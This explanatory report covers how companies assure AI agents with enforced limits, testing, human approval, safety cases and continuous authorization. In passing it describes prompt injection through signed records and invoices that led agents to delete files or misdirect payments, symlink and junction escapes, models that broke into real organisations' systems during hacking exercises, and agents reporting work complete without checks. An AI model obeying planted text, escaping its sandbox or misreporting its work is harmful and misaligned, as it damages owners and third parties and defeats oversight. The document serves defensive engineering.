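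**Backups** have to go back to before the damage began. If an agent slowly corrupts customer records for 40 days and the company keeps backups for 30, no clean copy is left. A restore drill should therefore test an old backup as well as the latest one. Staff should open the restored records, since file names can survive when the contents are missing. The drill also shows how long recovery takes and how much recent work is lost.

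### A guard under test

In October 2026, Leong tested a guard with agents running GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could delete files in a real directory tree only through the guard, which required a token naming the directory where deletion was allowed. The models never saw the token. In 1,350 trials, the guard allowed no deletions outside a token's scope.

The total number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In 750 of them, the software rejected a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record before calling a model. The most informative attempts are the 83 in which a model tried to delete something outside its token's scope. By the rule of three, 83 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.5%, and these attempts came from only 16 different attack texts. But for a guard that follows fixed rules, the number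 of attempts matters less than whether they cover all the ways a request can be misleading.

In 34 attempts, the model named a path inside the permitted directory that was really a link to a place outside it. An earlier version of the guard checked only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. The new version followed the link first and blocked them all. Windows junctions, which work much like these links, led a coding agent out of its test environment in the case of the 48,000 deleted files.

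Leong also found that the guard accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its calculated age was negative. That flaw has been fixed. The tool for listing files did not check paths, so the result applies only to deletion. Leong did not test simultaneous requests, stolen tokens or several other kinds of file link. Anyone adopting a similar guard should start with these cases, since more trials of the kinds that already passed would add very little evidence.

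The guard could not detect that a permitted deletion was unwanted. In 42 trials, the agent held a valid token and read a correctly signed record that contained an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted directory. It deleted files in 31. When Leong allowed the models longer outputs, the figure rose to 36, because the earlier limit had cut off one model's calls. The guard had enforced its policy correctly every time. An owner can limit this kind of damage by keeping irreplaceable files out of the permitted directory.

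### Rules that are hard to enforce

A directory is easy to define, but most rules people write for agents are vaguer. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines how many of the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain developers' instructions for Claude Code, the developers could have enforced with the product's built-in controls.

A program collected sentences containing words such as "must" and "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 sentences. Only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards for a match, the share was about 14% to 17%.

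A permission setting can enforce "never run npm publish", which forbids the command that releases a software package. It cannot enforce a rule to run that command only when preparing a release, because it can't detect whether a release is under way. It also cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't check what the files contain. A rule's wording doesn't show whether a permission setting can enforce it.

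Teams may enforce the other rules with their own scripts or other tools, which Yan did not check for. A scanner, for example, can catch many secrets before they enter a repository. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were new and little known. The study covers one product at one time, and the product's controls may improve.

An owner can do the same exercise on an agent's prompt. Existing controls will enforce some of the rules, and others will need a small program. The owner can sometimes replace a rule that depends on judgement with a blunter one that software can enforce, such as requiring approval for every release. The remaining rules depend on the model following them, so the owner has to test them as prompt-based safeguards.

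Sometimes neither the model nor the guard has the facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains three files with harmless names, but one is a planning document with pay guidance that the engineer is not allowed to see. The personnel department has placed it there temporarily. The request is honest, the employee is allowed to use the sharing tool, and nothing in the folder's listing reveals the problem.

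Wu and Gong built 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar ones in which the action was allowed. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. A filter that examined only content classified 68.8% of the actions correctly (guessing would have got about half right). A guard that could also look up who people were and which documents were restricted classified 93.0% correctly.

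These conditions favour the better guard, because Wu and Gong wrote the records it used and could make them complete, whereas real companies have out-of-date staff lists and unlabelled files. The cases were also designed to hide the relevant facts, so they don't show how often such violations happen in ordinary work. They do suggest enforcing the limit in the file service. If the planning document has its own access restriction, the service can refuse to share it with the engineer, no matter who asks.

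### Human approval has a failure rate

Companies often rely on a person to catch what software cannot judge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". AARM adds that software can send a request to the right person but cannot stop someone from deceiving or pressuring them. Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent approved fewer actions one by one as they got used to it.

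Attention is hard to sustain when almost every request is fine. Suppose a clerk reviews the 20 largest payments each day, or 7,300 a year, and five of those 7,300 are wrong, which is one in 1,460. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Singapore's framework treats a very low rejection rate as a possible warning sign, but a careful clerk would also have a very low rejection rate here.

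The owner can tell the two apart by planting false payment requests, for example 50 over a year, and setting the payment service to discard any the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 45, the estimated failure rate is 10%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. At 10%, approval would reduce wrongful payments by a factor of about ten, which is at the bottom of the range for SIL 1. The planted requests also make the clerk's task easier, because a bad payment then appears about once in every 134 requests. If the owner stops planting them, the measured rate may no longer apply.

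The result also depends on what the clerk sees. The planted cases should include some in which the agent's summary looks right but the account number is wrong. Even an alert clerk will miss all of these if they see only the summary.

People pay closer attention when they are asked less often, so the checks that trigger a request need to be accurate. If Reddy and colleagues' weakest gate had referred decisions to a person, 19 of every 20 referrals would have been false alarms.

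### Why the factors may not multiply

If a clerk misses one bad payment in ten and a fraud filter also misses one in ten, it is tempting to conclude that only one in 100 gets past both. That is correct only if the two fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for two ordinary safeguards with average failure rates p₁ and p₂:

chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be difficult for both.

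Suppose 90% of fraudulent invoices are crude and 10% are skilful. A filter misses 1% of the crude ones and half of the skilful ones, so it misses 5.9% overall. If the owner adds a second filter with the same rates, about 2.5% of the fraudulent invoices will get past both, which is about seven times the 0.35% found by multiplying the averages. The figure is higher because most of the invoices that get past the first filter are skilful ones, and the second filter also misses half of those. This happens even if the filters make their mistakes independently on each invoice.

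A second model that checks the first may do worse still. If both are the same model, they are likely to misread an invoice in the same way, and hidden instructions that deceive one may deceive the other. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that even different language models share much of their training data and, in a layered system, examine the same plan. Assessors have a related problem. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that doubts about one safeguard are often connected with doubts about the other. An assessor who discovers that the first filter's designers misunderstood the payment rules should have less confidence in the second filter too.

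Bensalem and colleagues give bounds that do not assume safeguards fail independently. Their three layers deal with different dangers, so the system is safe only if all of them work. If the layers fail 1%, 2% and 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 4%. When two safeguards protect against the same danger, it is cautious to assume the pair is only as good as the better one.

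An owner can earn more credit by making the safeguards really different. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Giving the checker different information probably helps more than choosing a different model. For example, the checker could compare the payment with the original purchase order without reading the invoice that may have deceived the agent.

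The owner should then test the safeguards together. The two filters in the example would let through about 25 of a realistic mix of 1,000 fraudulent invoices. That supports a combined reduction factor of about 40, whereas multiplying their separate results would have given nearly 290.

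## Choosing the evidence for each level of consequence

The less often an owner could tolerate an agent's worst result, the more evidence the agent needs. Suppose the company on the working scale, with annual revenue of $50 million, accepts an expected loss of $50,000 a year from any one agent. It can tolerate a $100,000 loss (the top of the moderate level) once in two years, a $2 million loss (the top of the serious level) once in 40 years, and the loss of a year's revenue once in 1,000 years.

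### From consequence level to evidence

The table below turns those frequencies into requirements. It combines the safety standards, the statistics of testing and the research on enforced limits. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and a larger or smaller company would need different numbers.

| Level | Claim to support | Tests of the agent | Analysis of enforced limits | Who checks | What blocks deployment |
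|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | People notice errors and undo them cheaply | 300 typical tasks | List everything the agent can reach | The builder | Access missing from the list, or errors nobody would notice |
| Moderate | The worst result happens at most once in 2 years | Number from the formula below, plus reworded requests and planted hostile text | Try every forbidden operation with the agent's own credentials; restore any data it could destroy | A colleague outside the project | A forbidden operation succeeds, or the agent fails more often than planned |
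| Serious | At most once in 40 years, and never through the model's error alone | As for moderate, plus attacks by skilled testers | Check each limit exhaustively; plant bad requests to test human approvers | A separate team | Nothing but the model's behaviour prevents the worst result |
| Severe | At most once in 1,000 years, and never through the failure of one limit | As for serious, plus attacks by a model at least as capable as the agent | Prove or completely check simple limits; try to break the others; test them together | An outside assessor | One fault could defeat every limit |

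From the moderate level up, this formula gives the number of test tasks:

clean trials = 3 × actions per year × years between tolerable failures ÷ factor credited to enforced limits

A trial fails if the agent attempts the harmful action, even if a limit stops it. The factor is how many times rarer the limits make the harm, for example 1,000 if the limit is a program that its owner is 99.9% sure has no fault. The owner runs the trials with the agent's prompt in place, so a separate factor for the prompt would count its effect twice. The formula covers only honest mistakes, and only the limits count as protection against an attacker.

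At the minor level, ordinary use is a low-risk way to learn about an agent, because each mistake does little harm and somebody corrects it. Testing the agent on the 300 tasks is meant to reveal common faults before the staff encounter them.

At the moderate level, the owner can no longer rely on learning this way. A leak can't be undone, so the evidence has to come before launch. The owner also has to try the forbidden operations rather than just read the configuration. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes three incidents involving Anthropic's models during hacking exercises run by other organisations. The models had been told that they were in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One attempt to open an outside web page would have revealed the error.

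The serious level needs enforced limits because a model's good behaviour cannot support a 40-year claim. If a control system wasn't built as a safety system, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not let its owner claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An agent following a prompt deserves no more trust than such a system.

A 1,000-year claim is too strong to rest on any one limit, because the owner would have to be almost certain that the limit has no fault and that nobody will ever misconfigure it. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) treats a requirement for SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a sign that the plant needs redesigning. The owner of a severe-rated agent should likewise try to remove access first, and gather the evidence in the last row only for access the agent needs.

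The "who checks" column follows IEC 61508. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted its independence rules for mining equipment. They recommend an independent person for SIL 1. For SIL 3, they recommend a separate department or an outside party and advise against relying on one independent person. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows that the 2010 edition still ties independence to the SIL. Sammarco and Fries also suggest considering more independence when a design is complex, the technology is new or there is no service history, and all three apply to most agents.

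Other proposals for agents take a similar approach. For its critical tier, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls for a formal safety analysis, attacks by independent testers, and a person who can intervene before harm becomes irreversible. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) raises the number of test scenarios and the pass mark as an agent gains autonomy, but it presents this as a design rule and offers no proof that it works.

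Using limits to lower an agent's rating risks circular reasoning. If a sandbox lowers the rating from severe to moderate, and the owner then checks the sandbox only to the moderate standard, nobody has established that the lower rating is right. Blocking access should therefore lower the rating only after someone has checked the block to the standard of the higher level, whereas removing access lowers it at once.

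### When a prompt is enough

A rule in a prompt is adequate as the only safeguard when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The worst credible result is tolerable at the failure rate the owner has measured for this agent.
2. Someone sees each error and can undo it before it does lasting harm.
3. Hostile text cannot reach the agent, whether in a request, a document, a web page or a tool's output.
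4. No useful credential is within the agent's reach.

Suppose an agent writes up 500 internal meetings a month in a shared folder, and its prompt tells it not to overwrite earlier notes. In tests it overwrites them 2% of the time, which would mean about ten times a month. The folder keeps old versions, attendees notice when notes are missing, and restoring them takes two minutes. Fixing these mistakes would take about 20 minutes a month, and building an enforced limit would probably take more time than it saved.

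If the agent starts including chat messages from outside guests, the 2% figure no longer means much, because a guest could write a message designed to make it overwrite the folder. If someone stores an administrator's password in the same folder, the worst result is worse than a missing set of notes. In either case the owner needs an enforced limit, even though the rule and the model haven't changed.

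These conditions practically limit prompt-only safeguards to the minor level. They also rule out many agents whose work sounds harmless, because any agent that reads email, web pages or suppliers' invoices fails the third condition.

### Rules that need judgement

Software can enforce more rules than many owners assume, at least for agents with a narrow job. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies for an airline and retail service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 security and safety requirements (74%). For 95% of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer cancelling it. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks eliminated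 a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Yan found that built-in controls fully covered only 4.4% of the security rules that developers had written for a coding agent. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues wrote their own checks for agents with a few dedicated tools, whereas Yan counted only the controls that came with a general-purpose product. The owner of a payments agent should therefore expect to enforce most of its rules, and the owner of a coding agent fewer. Hong and colleagues' 74% may not hold for real companies' policies, because a language model wrote most of one of the policies they studied.

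They could not enforce the requirements about tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and a program cannot easily tell what counts as asking. The developers could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would frustrate customers who ask in other words. *Sapien* (2026), a language for writing rules about sequences of tool calls, uses a language model to check such conditions by asking it one narrow question. That may be more reliable than one long prompt, but the owner still has to measure how accurate the model's judgements are.

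Translating a written policy into code can also go wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly check whether a formal rule matches its source, because ordinary language is ambiguous. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from airline and retail policies. One policy said to authenticate the user before any action, and the extracted rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate users. Only 10 of 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of 53 retail rules remained after automatic checks. Those rules reduced the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

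Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on records of earlier work. In the domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. Any owner with a few weeks of logs can run the same test before turning on a new rule.

When a rule needs judgement, a prompt is a useful supplement to limits on the agent's access, which the owner should tighten until the remaining failures are tolerable. Suppose suppliers send 400 invoices a year with charges that look out of line with the work, and a prompt tells the payments agent to query them. The agent still pays 60. If each overcharge could be as much as $10,000, the company could lose up to $600,000 a year. No program can recognise these charges, but a simple one can hold any payment that exceeds its purchase order by more than $500. The 60 mistakes then cost at most $30,000, within the company's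 $50,000 limit.

### Do prompts count as security controls?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, states in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt should not "be used as a security control". It adds that critical controls such as authorisation checks must be deterministic, auditable and independent of the model.

The best argument for this position is that average failure rates mean little in security. An attacker looks for wording that works and then reuses it, so a rule that stops 99% of test attacks may stop none of the attacks that matter. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by trying requests and watching the replies. A better model can greatly reduce violations without eliminating them. In the customer service tests by Hong and colleagues, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the share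 of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. There is also a risk that once an organisation counts prompts as a safeguard, somebody will use that to justify giving the agent wider access.

The case for partial credit comes from chemical plants, where engineers have long counted imperfect safeguards. In layer of protection analysis, a method for adding up the safeguards against a hazard, an alarm can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of up to 10. For an alarm to get this credit, Foord and colleagues require that it be independent of the control system and that the operator have time to respond and an effective action to take. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. If a company claims a factor of more than 10, the alarm and its operator become a safety system and must meet SIL 1 or SIL 2. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, an ordinary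 process control system can also reduce the estimated risk by a factor of at most 10, and engineers may count such systems at most twice for one hazard.

Giving no credit to these safeguards, or to a prompt that prevents 85% of an agent's honest mistakes, would overstate the risk and lead companies to spend money in the wrong places.

But operators don't usually face someone trying to make them ignore the alarm, so a prompt should get no credit against attackers. Against honest mistakes, it can get credit for the factor its owner has measured, up to 10. That credit applies only once for the whole prompt, because its rules tend to fail together. An owner who wants to claim more should treat the prompt as engineers treat a safety-related alarm, changing it only through a controlled process and retesting it after every change. In practice, the credit is mostly useful for rough estimates made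 before testing.

### The coding agent, with and without a production key

The coding agent does 2,000 tasks a year on its own machine. Its consequence rating is moderate because it could leak the source code, but severe if it can reach a production database key. The table compares the evidence the company must show at each rating.

| Evidence | Key within reach (severe) | Key removed (moderate) |
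|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Search for others, and test everything the key opens | Search for others |
| Main repository | Try to push, approve and delete with the agent's account | The same |
| Code review | Plant bad changes among the agent's real ones | The same |
| Outgoing connections | Have skilled testers and a capable model try to get data out | Try to send a dummy file out by 30 routes |
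| Live database | Put two independent limits on the key, and test them separately and together | Not needed |
| Backups | Try to delete them with the key, then restore one | Not needed |
| Test tasks with no failure | 6,000, if the limits earn a factor of 1,000 | 1,200, if the network limit earns a factor of 10 |
| Final check | Outside assessor | Colleague outside the project |

Without limits, the severe rating would require six million clean tasks (3 × 2,000 × 1,000), and the moderate rating would require 12,000. The 30 blocked routes justify the factor of 10, because 30 trials without a success rule out a success rate above about 10%. The routes should include uploads to sites the agent is allowed to use, such as public code libraries. If each test task takes ten minutes and the company runs ten copies of the agent at once, 1,200 tasks take 20 hours.

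Removing the key takes much less work than gathering the evidence in the middle column, but deleting the configuration file is not enough, because the key may also be in the agent's logs. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analysed 45 working sessions with coding agents and found strings that looked like credentials in the logs of 16. The company should therefore cancel the key and issue a new one to a separate deployment service that the agent cannot control.

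The agent can still affect production through a change that a reviewer wrongly approves, so the planted changes are on both lists. Reviewers shouldn't rely on the agent's report that it has tested its work. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes (range 17% to 36%) ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of the items that agents marked as complete after editing, 57.8% had no such check in between. The repository server can run the tests itself before anyone reviews a change.

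The deployment should stop if there is another production credential on the machine, if the agent's account can approve its own changes, or if a dummy file gets out. The company can usually fix any of these problems within a day and repeat the test. If the agent tries to send code to an outside address during the 1,200 tasks, the owner has to find out why, fix the cause and start the count again.

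### The infrastructure agent

The infrastructure agent makes 7,300 changes a year and is rated severe. With no limits, its owner would need about 22 million clean trials, which is 3,000 years of the agent's normal work.

The owner should begin with a hazard analysis. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. For each action, the analysts ask what harm could follow if the agent takes it, omits it, takes it at the wrong moment or stops partway. If the task is moving a database, for example, they would find that the agent might delete the old copy before the new one is complete. The paper then turns such findings into enforceable rules about data and the order of tool calls. In the database example, the rule would be that the agent cannot delete the old copy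 until a check confirms that the two copies match.

Two results are severe, and each needs two separate limits to prevent it. To prevent permanent loss of the customer database, the company removes the agent's permission to delete live storage and moves the backups to an account the agent has no credentials for. To prevent exposure of customer records, the company sets an account-wide policy that blocks any network change opening the database to the internet, and it protects the database with a password the agent doesn't have.

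The evidence list then looks like this:

1. Attempts at every forbidden operation on a disposable copy of the system, with the agent's own credential. They include attempts to grant itself new permissions.
2. A comparison of the backup with the original. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes software that, before an agent modifies a file, looks for an independent copy identical to the last byte. A record that the backup program ran is not enough for it. Staff should also restore both a recent and an old backup, within six hours.
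3. A check of the network policy against every type of change that could open a route to the database, and then an attempt to read records without the password while a route is open.
4. A search for anything that could defeat two limits at once, such as an administrator's login that works in both accounts.
5. Interruptions at each step of a database move, to show that staff can recover from all of them.
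6. Test changes on a copy of the system, in the number that the formula gives.

For the last item, the worst result still possible inside the limits is an outage for most customers, which is serious. The formula gives 3 × 7,300 × 40, or 876,000 trials. Suppose the company applies each change to one server first and reverses it automatically if anything breaks. If this catches all 300 realistic bad changes that the testers plant, the number of trials needed falls by a factor of 100, to 8,760. At five minutes each on 20 copies of the system, these trials take about a day and a half.

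An outside assessor should check the first four items, because the rating falls to "serious" only if those limits hold. A separate team inside the company can check the rest. Deployment should wait if any forbidden operation succeeds, if the restored records differ from the originals, or if one login opens both accounts.

Once the agent is running, not every change needs the same scrutiny. *CASEL* (2026), which mentions agents that write configurations for live optical networks, recommends choosing the check by an action's risk and reversibility. The infrastructure agent could add a server without asking, but changes to network rules would have to pass the policy, and a person would review deletions of live data. The prompt would cover what is left to the agent's judgement, such as asking when a server's purpose is unclear.

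### A safety case in miniature

A safety case explains why passing a set of tests makes a deployment safe, which a list of the tests does not. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents.

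*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating the versions, tasks and conditions a claim covers, the assumptions behind it, and the changes that would require a new assessment. A short case for one claim about the infrastructure agent might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot permanently destroy the customer database |
| Scope | The current model version, tools, credentials and two cloud accounts |
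| Argument | Permanent loss requires destroying the live data and every usable backup, and a different limit prevents each |
| Evidence for the first limit | Every attempt to delete live storage with the agent's credential failed |
| Evidence for the second limit | The agent has no credential for the backup account, and staff restored copies that were 1 day and 60 days old |
| Evidence that the limits are separate | The assessor found no login that opens both accounts |
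| Assumptions | Backups keep running, and nobody gives the agent a new credential |
| Remaining doubt | If the agent slowly corrupted records for more than 60 days, every backup would contain the damage |
| Reassess if | The model, tools, credentials or accounts change |

Writing down the remaining doubt exposes a gap that the tests did not. The company could close it by keeping one backup a month for a year and comparing a sample of old records with the live ones. Until then, an assessor should not accept the claim as written.

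Sammarco and Fries allow an assessor to accept a system, accept it with qualifications or reject it, and to describe a shortcoming as missing, insufficient or inappropriate evidence. In this case, evidence would be missing if no restore drill had been run, and insufficient if the drill had used only yesterday's backup. The model's public benchmark score would be inappropriate evidence, because it has no bearing on whether the backups are out of the agent's reach. Hsu and colleagues similarly don't consider a vendor's certification enough to classify a deployment.

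Safety cases have a mixed record. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the review showed how a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases are most likely to help when the author has to state the remaining doubts and someone else looks for more.

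### The payments agent and the documents assistant

The payments agent is ready for deployment once it can spend only from the daily account, software restricts it to approved payees, and a separate team has checked both limits, including with simultaneous payments. At 182,500 payments a year, the formula requires about 22 million clean trials, or 21,900 if the limits justify dividing that number by 1,000. The company can run 21,900 trials by replaying about six weeks of past payments.

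The list of payees won't prevent every misdirected payment. In a simulated bank, the rules that Yu and colleagues compiled blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack cases the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The company can usually recover such a payment from a regular supplier, so this weakness is tolerable if staff compare payments with invoices every day.

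The documents assistant needs little more than a test on 300 typical questions and a test of its permission check, in which the builder logs in as employees with different access rights. Together these take a few days. A prompt is enough for its other rules, such as naming the document behind each answer, as long as its answers still appear only on the screen of the person asking.

### The cost of asking too much

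Excessive requirements add expense and delay. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024), which adapts the aviation levels to the security of AI systems, cites estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software. At that rate, a documents assistant that would otherwise cost $5,000 to build would cost at least $100,000, and the company would probably go without it. The paper also warns that unnecessary burdens give developers a reason to game the system.

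Frequent approval requests tire people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

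Based on these results, human approvers reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.2 and the classifier by a factor of about 9. Anthropic used the results to promote its automatic mode, so a company should measure its own approvers before relying on either figure. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

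Some developers avoid the checks altogether by using a Claude Code setting that turns off every permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that they do this even though the setting's name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly attributes the choice to the work of setting up a sandbox, which is safe but has to be configured for each new capability. A strict rule that drives developers to this setting protects a company less than a moderate rule they would follow. Hsu and colleagues take this into account by classifying agents on their approval logs. If people approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as one that acts without approval, whatever its settings require.

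DORA, a research programme on how software teams work, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows software delivery. Its researchers found no evidence that such approval reduces failed changes. This is a real objection to the independent checks in the evidence table. It applies less to one assessment before launch than to approval of every change, and least of all if the assessor does more than read documents. Sammarco and Fries want the assessor to choose tests and watch them run.

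To avoid box-ticking, the owner can write down, before gathering each piece of evidence, what result would stop the deployment. If no result would, the owner can drop that item. The owner can also limit detailed work to the few functions that need it. Foord and colleagues described a fairly typical offshore gas platform where 281 of the 300 safety functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

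The same applies to a single agent's actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notifying someone of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for the rest. It also recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies, so that an absent reviewer doesn't stall the agent.

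An owner can get some use from an agent before collecting all the evidence. *CAGE-1* (2026) defines five levels of readiness, from a sandboxed experiment to an agent that runs approved workflows by itself, and advises most companies to start with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for a person to approve. The infrastructure agent could spend its first months writing changes that engineers review and apply themselves. It wouldn't need credentials that let it change anything, and every change the engineers rejected would become a test case.

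## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

The safety case for the infrastructure agent applies to one model version, one set of tools and credentials, and two cloud accounts. Few companies will keep all of these fixed for a year. The vendor retires the model, an engineer adds a tool, or someone creates a credential to fix an urgent problem. Tests that were sound several months earlier may then provide little evidence about the agent now in use.

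*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test result can remain valid because the test was sound, yet no longer apply because the agent now works under conditions the test did not cover. For example, if the vendor replaces the coding agent's model, the 1,200 clean tasks are still a true record of the old model but don't support a claim about the new one.

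Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in a calm market. If the market is then severely disrupted, the assumptions behind the tests no longer hold, even though the model, tools and credentials are unchanged. Other agents rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills as they work, so their behavior can drift from what was tested without anyone installing an update.

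### What to repeat after a change

Repeating every test after every change would take so much work that owners would soon stop doing it. They only need to repeat the tests that depend on what changed.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All tests of the agent's behaviour, and barriers tested only against a weaker model | The full number of test tasks, hostile text, and attempts to break out of the sandbox |
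| New prompt or harness | Tests of behaviour, including the measured effect of the prompt's rules | The test tasks, with reworded requests and hostile text |
| New tool | The list of what the agent can reach, and the consequence rating | The list and the rating, then forbidden operations and tasks that use the tool |
| Accumulated memory or learned skills | Tests that began with a fresh session | A sample of test tasks, starting from a copy of the current memory |
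| New or wider credential | The list of what the agent can reach, and any claim that two limits are separate | Every forbidden operation, and the search for a login that defeats both limits |
| New host, network or account | Sandbox, network and backup checks | An attempt to connect to the outside, and a restore drill |
| Different mix of work | Measured failure rates | Test tasks drawn from recent work |
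| Fewer or busier reviewers | The measured failure rate of human approval | Planted bad requests |
| No known change | Anything that can decay unnoticed, such as backups | Restore drills and searches for stray credentials, on fixed dates |

Changing the model requires the most retesting, but some evidence remains valid. The payments agent would have to replay its 21,900 past payments, whereas a proof that the spending cap holds would still apply because it does not depend on the model. Enforced limits therefore take less work to maintain, and they are also easier to check. Retesting a prompt change takes much more work than making it, so an owner may want to group prompt changes into one release a month.

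The owner also has to notice that something has changed. Every night, a script can compare the model version, prompt, tools and permissions with the tested ones and stop the agent if they differ. It can't detect a change that a vendor makes without a new version number. Running a fresh sample of 50 test tasks each night would help detect such changes, but only large ones. If the failure rate had risen to one in 100, each night's sample would have only about a 40% chance of including a failure.

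### Continuous authorization

Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes software that adjusts an agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes. The paper appeared in November 2026 and calls the approach Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). It works as follows:

1. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do.
2. The software records each piece of evidence together with the conditions it assumes. Evidence counts only while it is both valid and applicable.
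3. The evidence that counts supports claims, for example that the agent trades within its risk limits in a normal market.
4. A policy converts the supported claims into the authority now in force. This covers which actions the agent may take, up to what amount, and which of them need approval. It can never exceed the ceiling.
5. When something changes, the software re-examines the evidence and claims that depend on it. If the agent's authority changes as a result, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one.
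6. Every approved action carries the epoch in which the software approved it. Just before the action takes effect, a checkpoint compares that number with the current epoch and rejects the action if they differ.

Suppose the software approves a trading order in epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. Before it reaches the broker, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The checkpoint rejects the order, and the agent has to request approval again under the new limit. A program that treated the earlier approval as final would have sent the order. A system that checked only for policy edits or withdrawn permissions would have missed the change, because neither had occurred.

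Delayed actions are a known weakness of ordinary permissions. Shajari cites a case from OWASP in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old approval. Similarly, the infrastructure agent could run a database move on Sunday using Friday's approval, even if the relevant permissions had changed in between.

Shajari tested a prototype only in simulated trading. In controlled scenarios, the prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, and it blocked outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. This shows that the mechanism can work as designed. The tests did not cover a change that arrives between the final check and the action. The system carrying out the action would have to guard against that.

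The larger problem is that the software can respond only to changes it detects. It would not have helped PocketOS, where nobody had recorded what the stray token could do. Someone also has to write down the assumptions behind each test, and will probably miss some. A company with one or two agents can get much of the benefit by storing those assumptions with the test results and having the nightly script check the ones it can.

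### Widening access on a track record

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes that agents lose autonomy quickly and regain it slowly. After one failed check, the agent immediately needs a higher level of assurance, such as a person's approval, for that kind of action. The requirement falls again only after the agent's pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several evaluation periods. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that is not a standard.

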